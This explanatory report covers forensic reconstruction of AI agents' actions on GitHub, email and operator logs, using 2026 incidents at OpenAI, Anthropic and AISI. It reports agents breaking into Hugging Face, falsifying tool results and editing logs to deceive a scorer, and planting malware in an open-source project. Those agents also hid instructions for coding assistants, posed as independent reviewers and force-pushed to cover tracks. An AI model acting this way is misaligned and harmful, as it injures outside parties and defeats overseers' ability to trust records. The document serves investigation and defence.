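# Reconstructing what an AI agent did across GitHub, email and other online services

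## What investigators must establish and where the records are

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. Its operator is the organisation or person that runs it. If an agent acts only on its operator's machines, the operator can usually find out what happened by reading its own logs. But agents also act on platforms, which are services the operator does not control, such as the code-hosting site GitHub, an email provider or a wiki. Several parties then hold the evidence, and some of it can disappear before anyone looks for it. Reconstruction means establishing, from the records that survive, what the agent did and for whom.

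Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in their security tests had acted on outside systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared how the incidents were discovered. Hugging Face, the model-hosting company affected in OpenAI's case, noticed before OpenAI did. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old test runs, and AISI's security staff saw unusual network traffic. Accounts of the Hugging Face case include OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a separate report by three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

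### One pull request and the records it leaves

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods. OpenAI tried it out on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it found a real improvement and submitted it to the contest's public GitHub page as pull request 287. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it and used the idea.

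Git, the program GitHub is built on, stores a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit is a saved state of the project with an author, a time and a message, such as "octocat, 14:02, fix crash on startup". A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project's code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it brings together the conversation about the change, the commits, automated test results and a line-by-line comparison of the files.

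When an agent opens a pull request like this one, the first trace is on the operator's side. The agent can act only through tool calls. A tool call consists of a request, such as to run a command, fetch a page or send a message, and the result that comes back. For example, the request might be "Upload these commits to GitHub", and the result would be GitHub's acceptance or error message. The transcript is the operator's step-by-step record of the whole run, with the instructions, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the transcripts of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In those transcripts, each tool call has an identifier that is repeated in the matching result, so an investigator can pair the two.

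The machine's connections also pass through network equipment, which can keep a network log. An entry might show that the machine connected to GitHub at 14:02:11 and sent 48 kilobytes. Encryption usually keeps the content out of such a log, but the log is valuable because the agent does not write it. Each end of the connection has an IP address, a number that computers use to reach one another on the internet (such as 203.0.113.7). GitHub can log the address the upload came from. That address may belong to the operator or to a cloud company that rents machines to the operator. If the agent used an anonymity network such as Tor, the logged address belongs to a relay unrelated to either.

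GitHub's public event feed shows when the pull request was opened and lists an "actor", which GitHub defines as the user that triggered the event. The account's private email addresses, the IP address used at registration and the access logs are not public. GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* explain which legal order investigators need to obtain each.

GitHub also emails people who follow the project, so the maintainer's mailbox holds the description as it stood when the email was sent. GitHub's *Email notification headers* explains the technical lines at the top of the message, which link it to the discussion thread and give the reason the maintainer received it. If the agent later rewrites the description, the email doesn't change, and neither does the copy in a public archive, a collection of public web or GitHub activity kept by someone other than the platform or the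 agent. GH Archive, for instance, has saved GitHub's public events in hourly files since February 2011.

The speedrun case also left an unplanned kind of trace. Several later record-setting entries cite pull request 287, and closing it did not remove those citations. One of these entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

### Hashes, force pushes and signatures

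How far an investigator can trust these copies depends on a few technical tools. The most useful is the hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing any part of the file changes its hash. Under the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two parties who each hold a copy of a transcript can compare hashes to see whether the copies are identical.

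Git identifies each commit by a hash of its files, author line, date, message and the previous commit's hash. Altering an old commit therefore changes its hash and the hash of every later commit. This makes tampering detectable, but the commit may have contained false information from the start. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the machine that creates the commit, and an agent can set these to anything.

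An ordinary push uploads commits to a platform and adds them to the end of a branch, which is one line of a project's history. A force push replaces the branch's existing history. If an agent has uploaded a file containing a password, it can rewrite the commit without the password and force-push the clean version, and visitors to the branch will then see only that version. Traces of the replacement may survive elsewhere. GitHub's sample push event, for example, includes the hash of the latest commit on the branch before the push and the hash of the latest commit after it.

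A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. When a programmer signs a commit, others can confirm that her key was used to sign exactly that content. The signature is weaker evidence of who made the commit, because an agent working on her laptop while the key is unlocked produces commits with signatures as valid as her own.

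### Six questions about one action

What happened is usually the easiest thing to establish. The public page, the maintainer's email and the archive copy all show that a pull request with a certain text existed.

The order of events is harder to establish because the times come from different clocks. A commit's date comes from the machine that made it, while an event's date comes from GitHub's servers, and GitHub warns that events can take from 30 seconds to six hours to appear in the public feed. The order can change the meaning of an act. Editing a description before anyone has complained is routine, but the agent in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) edited its earlier activity after a public challenge, to make that activity look harmless.

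The event record shows which account took an action. Investigators must infer which agent and which operator were behind the account, a step called attribution. The technical report excerpted by Willison (2026) describes how the AISI agent used a second GitHub account that posed as another human endorsing its code. Later agents found and reused accounts that it had left behind. So one agent may use several accounts, and several agents may use the same account. A person can also log in and use an account directly.

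An investigator who identifies the agent and its operator must still establish which instructions the agent acted on. Someone who saw only the public page of pull request 287 could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had decided to enter the contest. In fact, the model had two conflicting instructions. OpenAI's was to use Slack, and the contest's was to send results as a pull request. The model followed the contest's. The investigator needs the operator's records to see both. Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each action by origin: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent on its own, or indeterminate. They class this as interpretation, separate from the factual timeline of what the agent did. Many actions will probably fall into the indeterminate category.

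Finally, investigators must establish what the agent knew, which they cannot determine from its instructions alone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that broke into real systems, although every prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. One recognised that its target was real and continued, another suspected this but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and the third concluded that its target was real and stopped. An investigator with only the victims' server logs could hardly distinguish the first two. The main evidence for such differences is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Even with that trace, AISI could not say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

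In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish what happened, what caused it and who is answerable. They say that each needs its own standard of evidence, and that only the last is what regulators and courts require. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) makes the auditor's question an input to the method, because the relevant history depends on the question. For example, the chain of messages that explains why an agent refunded a customer may differ from the one that explains why it refunded that amount.

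An investigator can also answer a single question correctly without evidence for the answer. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using 64 cases from a simulated bank. For example, the agent might cite its source as "in-3" before making a payment. Two language models acted as investigators, in one condition without the table that linked "in-3" to a particular document. In 28 cases, the right response was that the evidence did not establish which document the agent had cited. One of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet, named a source anyway in 26 of those cases and was right in 22.

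Getting 22 of 26 answers right would be a decent quiz score, but for forensic purposes all 26 are guesses, and nobody reading them could tell which four were wrong. Both readers gave more properly supported answers once they had the table. The test is small and covers only exact text matches in a simulated setting, but the lesson also applies to GitHub, where the link between a run number in the operator's system and an account name on the platform tends to be missing. If nobody saved that link, investigators are still guessing when they match the two, however confident they are.

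### Who holds the records

According to Lowenstein Sandler, the record in such cases is spread across parties that have different interests in how it is interpreted. The main holders are listed below.

| Holder | What it can see | What it could alter | Whose interest it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, transcript, network log, the passwords and keys it gave the agent | Nearly all of this, unless a copy sits outside its control | Its own; it wants to find the fault and may be liable for it |
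| Model provider (sometimes also the operator) | Text sent to and from the model, including reasoning it may show customers only in summary | Its own logs, and how much reasoning it passes on | Its own, and its customers' privacy |
| Platform | Public content, account details, IP addresses, access logs | Anything on its servers; it may also remove content that breaks its rules | Its business and its users, including the holder of the suspect account |
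| Person contacted | Emails and messages as they arrived, and effects on their own machine | Their own mailbox and files | Their own, often as the injured party |
| Public archive | Public events or pages at the moment of copying | Its own copies, though earlier downloads may expose a change | Researchers and the public; it seldom has a stake in the case |

The operator holds the most informative records and often has the most to lose from them. Sardianos and colleagues write that "the record is produced by the suspects", meaning both agents that expect an investigation and people who control part of the logging. Hashing and signing the logs proves that nobody changed the existing entries, but an operator can still leave things out. It could hand over a signed transcript of run 12 and never mention run 13. If run 13 pushed code to GitHub, though, GitHub will have a record of an event that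 matches nothing in the operator's files. Sardianos and colleagues argue that a dishonest record-keeper can't be defeated from inside its own systems, and that the most one can hope for is that outside records expose its omission as an inconsistency.

The table has no row for the agent, which keeps no archive of its own but may be able to alter archives kept by others. It can edit its comments on a platform, and it can also edit the operator's transcripts if it has write access to the folder where they are kept. Lowenstein Sandler therefore advises organisations to ask whether an agent needs write access to systems that might later become evidence.

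Every service has a retention period, after which it deletes a record, so the holder may have nothing left to hand over. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers have prompts, reasoning traces and logs that outsiders lack, and that these records are not permanent. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI then offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, and GitHub's public feed goes back 30 days. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies rehearse by choosing one consequential task that an agent performed and finding out, from records alone, what instructions it had, which credentials it used, whom it contacted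 and which of those records would still exist 90 days later.

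## Records kept by the agent's operator

How far an investigator can trust an operator's transcripts depends on which program wrote them and where that program ran.

### Logs inside and outside the container

A control program passes each of the model's tool calls to a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and software, and returns the output to the model. One step might consist of the model's reasoning ("I should see which files are here"), a request to list the folder, and the result, "notes.txt, target.c". The control program adds each step to the transcript, normally on a machine the agent can't access.

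Software inside the container also keeps logs, such as the shell's command history. These are weaker evidence because the agent can often edit or delete them. A suspicious command in such a log is still useful to an investigator, but the lack of one does little to show that the agent ran none.

The OpenAI and Hugging Face case is a good test of both kinds of log because the agents wanted to change the record. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. The agents had found a shortcut for working out their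 flags but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents commonly edited the logs they could reach inside their containers. The edits did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded. The agents usually suspected this; one reasoned that the scorer "likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps".

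Even a transcript written outside the container can omit some of an agent's activity. An agent can start a script that keeps running in the background, and the script's later actions may not pass through the control program. One agent left a script that posted to the message board whenever a certain program ran. One of the script's posts appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, although the transcript may also be missing its final part.

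Containers also occasionally reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the most recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. One agent later reasoned about messages it had sent but did not remember.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all of their material dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did in what order and whether they tried to hide it. It did not cover the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else.

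The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

They began their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the end they had about 285. Late on the last day they also got a copy of the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were pieces of some 6,000 files that agents had split up for posting. About 63,000 were ordinary messages.

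On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers checked how much of the activity the transcripts contained. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them, finding the author in three cases. OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. It repeated the researchers' check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

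For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler search. It pulled every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July, for the two models involved, that contained the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 together with the earlier ones. The researchers then traced another 100 random messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact tool call | 93 |
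| Found the likely agent or its script, but not the moment of writing | 6 |
| Found nothing | 1 |

They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The set contained only a bit over 90% of that activity because many transcripts were missing stretches or endings.

This is a much better test than asking an operator whether it has handed over everything, because the board and the transcripts are separate records. But if an agent attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, the final search would miss it and the test would not reveal the omission. The researchers also found agents exchanging files through outside services, though their scans suggested that this was a small part of the traffic.

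The board may not be intact either. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran Artifactory. The researchers saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed. However, they had no transcripts from those last days.

The fuller set of records changed the findings. Until the third visit, the researchers had thought "PHASEONE", which appeared repeatedly on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On that visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work, and that agents had falsified tool calls.

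#### Times, AI readers and redactions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not recover the missing times within the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them from steps where an agent had learned the real time, for example by running the "date" command. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, the researchers would place step 110 at 14:05.

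To check the method, the researchers hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the check is weakest for long stretches without any. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. An investigator could safely use the estimated times to tell which day an agent joined the attack, but often not which of two agents acted first.

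Most transcripts were far too long to read, often many millions of tokens (word fragments). The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol searched every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. Other agents investigated the results and wrote well over a thousand pages about them.

The researchers call these analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request at Hugging Face titled "Draft: CI diagnostics". The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers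 asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the pull request.

Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. They spot-checked what they could, and say six days would have been far too short without AI help. The counts from simple text searches are therefore more reliable than the rest of their report, especially the accounts of what particular agents were doing, which are the least reliable part.

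OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and paraphrases replace some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it trained the main model and how often containers reset. According to the title page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

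The researchers also disclose that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings. They added some anecdotes after leaving OpenAI's premises, when they could no longer check them against the data.

### Falsified tool calls

Agents began to falsify tool results on 9 July. By 11 July they could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The transcript then matched what the control program had received, but that information was false. In one case an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

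Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. The preparations appear in the transcript, so an investigator who spots them knows where to start distrusting the results. The agents' reasoning often gave the tests away, because they made little effort to disguise it.

The true number is probably higher. The AI sweep missed some cases that the researchers knew about from other evidence, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Falsification often happened in background processes, which Sol found hard to follow. The sweep would also miss any falsification done well enough to leave no trace, and some may fall in parts of the transcripts that have been lost.

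The researchers doubt that the agents managed an undetectable forgery, because they would expect to have seen some attempts between these crude tests and one that good. That argument is reasonable for the period up to 13 July but weaker for the following week, when agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure. Keeping a log outside the container protects it only while the agent is confined there. On 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to alter any records.

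OpenAI describes the tampering differently, writing that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read some other log, but OpenAI does not say that they do. If they read the same transcripts, they too received false results. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it.

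### Searching for incidents that nobody has noticed

An operator can also hold the record of an incident for months without anyone understanding it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

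Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 old transcripts for incidents, all from cybersecurity tests in which it believed its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, it used AI agents to search them. It reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed. Those runs also had internet access. In one of them, which dated from January 2026, an early Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for a fourth incident.

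A search's recall is the share of real cases it finds. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts, but its recall suffered because it left out the set containing the fourth incident. OpenAI's first selection for Wijk and colleagues had a similar gap. Work with outside investigators, who needed a more complete set than each company had first put together, revealed both gaps. An operator that searches only where it expects trouble cannot easily notice what it left out.

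Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, which included training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

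Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches 70% of such incidents would catch all four about a quarter of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than the unknown ones, since earlier searches had already found them. Claude never saw the 98% of transcripts that the first scan passed over. Wijk and colleagues could measure their coverage better because they could sample from a second record, the message board. Anthropic could have done the same with a complete network log of connections leaving the test machines, by picking 100 outside connections at random and checking how many the search had flagged.

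A second weakness is that the agent's own reasoning can mislead an AI reader. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Sol made much the same mistake with the pull request at Hugging Face. The wide search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so AI readers don't always make this mistake, but an investigator would do well to have some of the records read without the agent's reasoning.

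Retention also mattered here, because the January incident came to light about seven months later. A company that deleted its test transcripts after 30 days would never have found it. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are considerably broader than those at OpenAI.

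### The same attack from the victim's side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". Nobody had yet connected the intrusion to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July through Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved from someone's account at an outside storage service. OpenAI's agents had been using the account to store credentials and attack tools. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials it had found.

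Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Neither company had worked this out from its own records alone.

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters. Most of the detail came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. The agents had broken into a Modal cloud customer's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them to shell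 commands, then to its own platform logs. The agents had encrypted many of their attack programs, and Hugging Face deciphered most of these using openly available AI models.

So the victim's reconstruction depends heavily on the weaker kind of log. The agents had full control of the sandbox and could have edited anything in it. Hugging Face's own servers provide a check only on actions that reached Hugging Face.

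| | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Logs from the outside sandbox; its own platform logs | Transcripts, internal systems, files from the storage account | Transcripts and the message board |
| Dates covered | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Who attacked | "The agent" | Agents running two models | About 700 agents, running two models |
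| Main aim | To steal the test solutions | To find solutions online | To learn how the scorer worked |

The biggest difference is in the number of attackers. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents looked like a single intruder because they shared one base and one set of stolen credentials, and only the operator's records show how many there were.

The accounts agree well on when things happened. OpenAI puts the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at about 09:40. OpenAI puts the first command that agents ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at about 16:00. Hugging Face's daily counts, as given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, peak at 7,677 actions on 11 July, which was also the message board's busiest day. The two sets of counts come from machines with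 different owners, so their agreement is strong evidence that both are roughly right.

OpenAI's account differs in some details from that of Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI says that an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while the researchers say that it found two. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt board to 16:01 on 8 July, and the researchers date it to about 23:00. OpenAI may have counted a test entry as the first message. According to the researchers, the agent that started the board discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory, made some test entries, and only seven hours later used a folder name to ask for help.

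They also describe the motive differently. Hugging Face only infers it, while Wijk and colleagues had the agents' reasoning. Sol sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, tagging 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. At least 86 agents had both tags, so the accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

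At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every one that the researchers had identified as a main coordinator of the attack. Hugging Face's count fell by about half that day. The researchers think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what, and OpenAI's report does not explain it. Anyone with only the victim's logs might instead conclude that the attackers had found what they wanted or were trying to avoid notice.

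OpenAI's response may also have destroyed some evidence. On 20 July, the day it copied the message board, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Its staff also wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines that they knew of. These are normal steps for stopping an intruder, but reinstalling a machine destroys its local logs unless someone copies them first, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone did.

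It is also unclear how much survives of the messages from before 6 July. Agents had been using an earlier board since May, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that rebuilding Artifactory after an outage cleared it as a side effect. OpenAI also told Wijk and colleagues that the change had erased the messages. However, OpenAI's technical report says that staff preserved the old system's storage when they took it offline, and the report's table of events gives exact times for several messages from May and June. Some record of the earlier board therefore survives, in the old storage or in transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from that period and none of the board's messages.

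## What GitHub, email providers and websites record and delete

OpenAI's agents left most of their messages on OpenAI's own servers. The agents in AISI's tests worked largely in public, on GitHub and by email, so strangers saw what they did and kept some of the evidence. The agents, GitHub and AISI later removed parts of the public record.

### The attack on myNetwork

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI gave seven models open internet access and tested them on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for an agent to break into. AISI found that agents had acted beyond the test's limits on the live internet 19 times, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These numbers don't allow a fair comparison between the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source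 Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI's technical report does not establish that the models ran under matching conditions.

The most serious actions came from one 34.5-hour Mythos 5 run. Gooding recounts in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent searched the internet for words associated with the range, and chance matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with the test. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically install new versions of a real program, myNetwork, so it set out to plant malware in that program.

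When the agent tried to register a GitHub account through Tor, a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated sign-ups) stopped it, but no test appeared when it switched to a different proxy. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* gives the account's username as miraholt31. The agent used the account to open a pull request that contained a working bug fix and a hidden program for downloading malware. It also opened an issue (a public bug report) on another project by the same developer and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in it. It then sent the two developers emails under invented names, including five file transfers. It put malware in two of the transfers and used the others to urge the maintainer to merge and release the change.

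Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. In response, the agent edited its earlier posts, force-pushed a cleaned-up version of the branch, and said the malicious code was an accidental leftover from private testing. It then used a second account, lbrandt-dev, to pose in the discussion as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Demir told Reuters that he did not realise he was arguing with AI agents and that he began to doubt his own conclusion. The maintainer closed the pull request.

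One Mythos 5 agent published a GitHub access token, which works like a password, in a public gist (a page for sharing snippets of code). Agents in separate runs found the token, took control of the account, and left one another instructions in a shared repository. Files from the first agent's run also executed in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating the outside code that projects rely on. GitHub suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human.

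AISI discovered all this on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. It stopped the runs within an hour, then reviewed all 212,840 messages in the 122 transcripts. The table shows where an investigator would look for evidence of each step.

| What the agent did | Outside record and its holder | What AISI's transcripts add |
|---|---|---|
| Researched the developers | Possibly page requests (GitHub) | The searches, and the mistaken link to the test |
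| Registered two accounts | Sign-up details, including the proxy's address (GitHub) | Which run registered them, and the failed attempts through Tor |
| Opened the pull request | Commits and description (GitHub); notification email (maintainer) | The purpose of the hidden code |
| Hid instructions in an issue | The issue's raw text (GitHub) | The plan to target coding assistants |
| Sent five file transfers | Emails (developers); upload and download logs (transfer service) | That one agent used all the sender names |
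| Edited posts and force-pushed | Edit histories and push records (GitHub); earlier notification emails (maintainer) | The reason for the changes |
| Endorsed its own code | Comments and both accounts' access logs (GitHub) | The plan to make the comment look independent |
| Reused another run's account | Access logs (GitHub) | Which runs used it |

The endorsement shows how much the transcript can add. On the public page, two users agreed with each other. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces from the technical report, the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". GitHub's logs might have shown both accounts using the same proxy, but that wouldn't prove coordination, because unrelated people also share proxies.

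The transcript doesn't show what happened on the developers' side, so AISI could not establish whether they had opened the file transfers. The transfer service's download log or the developers' own computers might show whether they did.

The published accounts also differ on when Demir tested the suspicious code. Gooding writes that he ran it in an isolated container before warning the maintainer, which briefly let the agent run commands in the container. SC Media reports that he confirmed his suspicions in a sandbox after the argument. He may well have run two tests. Comparing GitHub's timestamps for his comments with the point in the transcript where his container connected to the agent should settle the order of events.

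### What GitHub keeps and for how long

A Git commit records an author and a committer, with a date for each. The author date normally shows when someone first wrote the change, and the committer date shows when someone last created or rewrote the commit. If an agent writes a change at 14:02 and amends it at 19:40, Git by default keeps 14:02 as the author date and records 19:40 as the committer date. A gap like this suggests that the commit was rewritten, but programmers also rewrite commits for innocent reasons, and an agent can set both dates to anything.

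GitHub labels a changed comment as edited and lets anyone who can read the project open the earlier versions. But the comment's author, or anyone with write access to the project, can delete an earlier version from the edit history. The history then still shows that an edit took place, but not the old text. An agent could therefore hide a malicious instruction by editing its comment and then deleting the original version.

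GitHub also keeps logs of account activity. A personal account has a security log, which lists events such as sign-ins and new access tokens. An organisation's account has an audit log, which covers its members and settings. On GitHub's enterprise plan, the audit log also covers Git events such as pushes and downloads of code. GitHub's documentation gives the following retention periods for these logs.

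| Record | Retention period | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Git events in an organisation's audit log | 7 days | The organisation's owners |
| Public events feed | 30 days, up to 300 events | Anyone |
| Personal security log | 90 days | The account holder |
| Logs of automated tests run on GitHub | 90 days by default | People who can read the project |
| Deleted repository | Usually restorable for 90 days | Its former owner |
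| Other events in an organisation's audit log | 180 days | The organisation's owners |
| Commits, comments and edit histories | No fixed limit | People who can read the project |

These periods can change, so an investigator should check the documentation at the start of a case. GitHub shortened the events feed from 90 days to 30 in 2025. The feed is also limited to 300 events, so an agent that posts constantly could push its own earlier activity out within a day or two. GitHub may keep internal records after its users can no longer see them, and a legal preservation request can stop it from deleting them.

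AISI's agents created their own accounts, so their passwords should be in the transcripts. An operator with those passwords could sign in and export the security log without waiting for GitHub, unless the account is suspended.

Automated test logs can be misleading. The malware in the myNetwork pull request checked whether it was running in an automated test and, if so, stayed inactive. A log of a successful test would therefore be genuine but would not show what the code did on a developer's computer.

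The text on a page can be false too. The technical report's timeline, as Willison describes it, includes a fake bot message that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged. GitHub records a real approval as a separate review by a particular account, so an investigator should look for that review and treat the message only as evidence that someone posted it.

### Edits, force pushes, suspensions and deletions

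Each way of removing material from GitHub leaves different traces. Editing a comment replaces its visible text, but readers can usually still see the old text with one click. The edit doesn't change the rest of the thread, so replies that quote the original wording also remain.

A force push removes commits from the branch, but the pull request's page normally shows a line such as "miraholt31 force-pushed the branch from 3f2a91c to 8be07d4", where the two codes are the beginnings of commit hashes. GitHub often still shows the replaced commit to anyone who has its hash, although it may eventually delete commits that no branch uses. Public archives sometimes also keep the hash.

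The myNetwork malware went through three versions, each replacing the previous one after someone flagged it. A researcher who downloaded the branch at the end would get only what the agent had left there. To recover the sequence, she would need to list every force push and fetch each replaced commit separately.

Suspending an account usually hides more. Other users may no longer see its profile, repositories or comments on other people's projects. Replies from other accounts remain, so a reader might find Demir's warning without the comments he was answering. GitHub may still have the hidden material on its servers and can restore it if an appeal succeeds.

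If the account holder deletes a GitHub account, GitHub removes its repositories but keeps its comments on other people's projects, reassigning them to a placeholder user called "ghost". If the agent had deleted both miraholt31 and lbrandt-dev, both accounts' comments in the discussion would have appeared under "ghost", and the page would not have shown which account wrote which comment.

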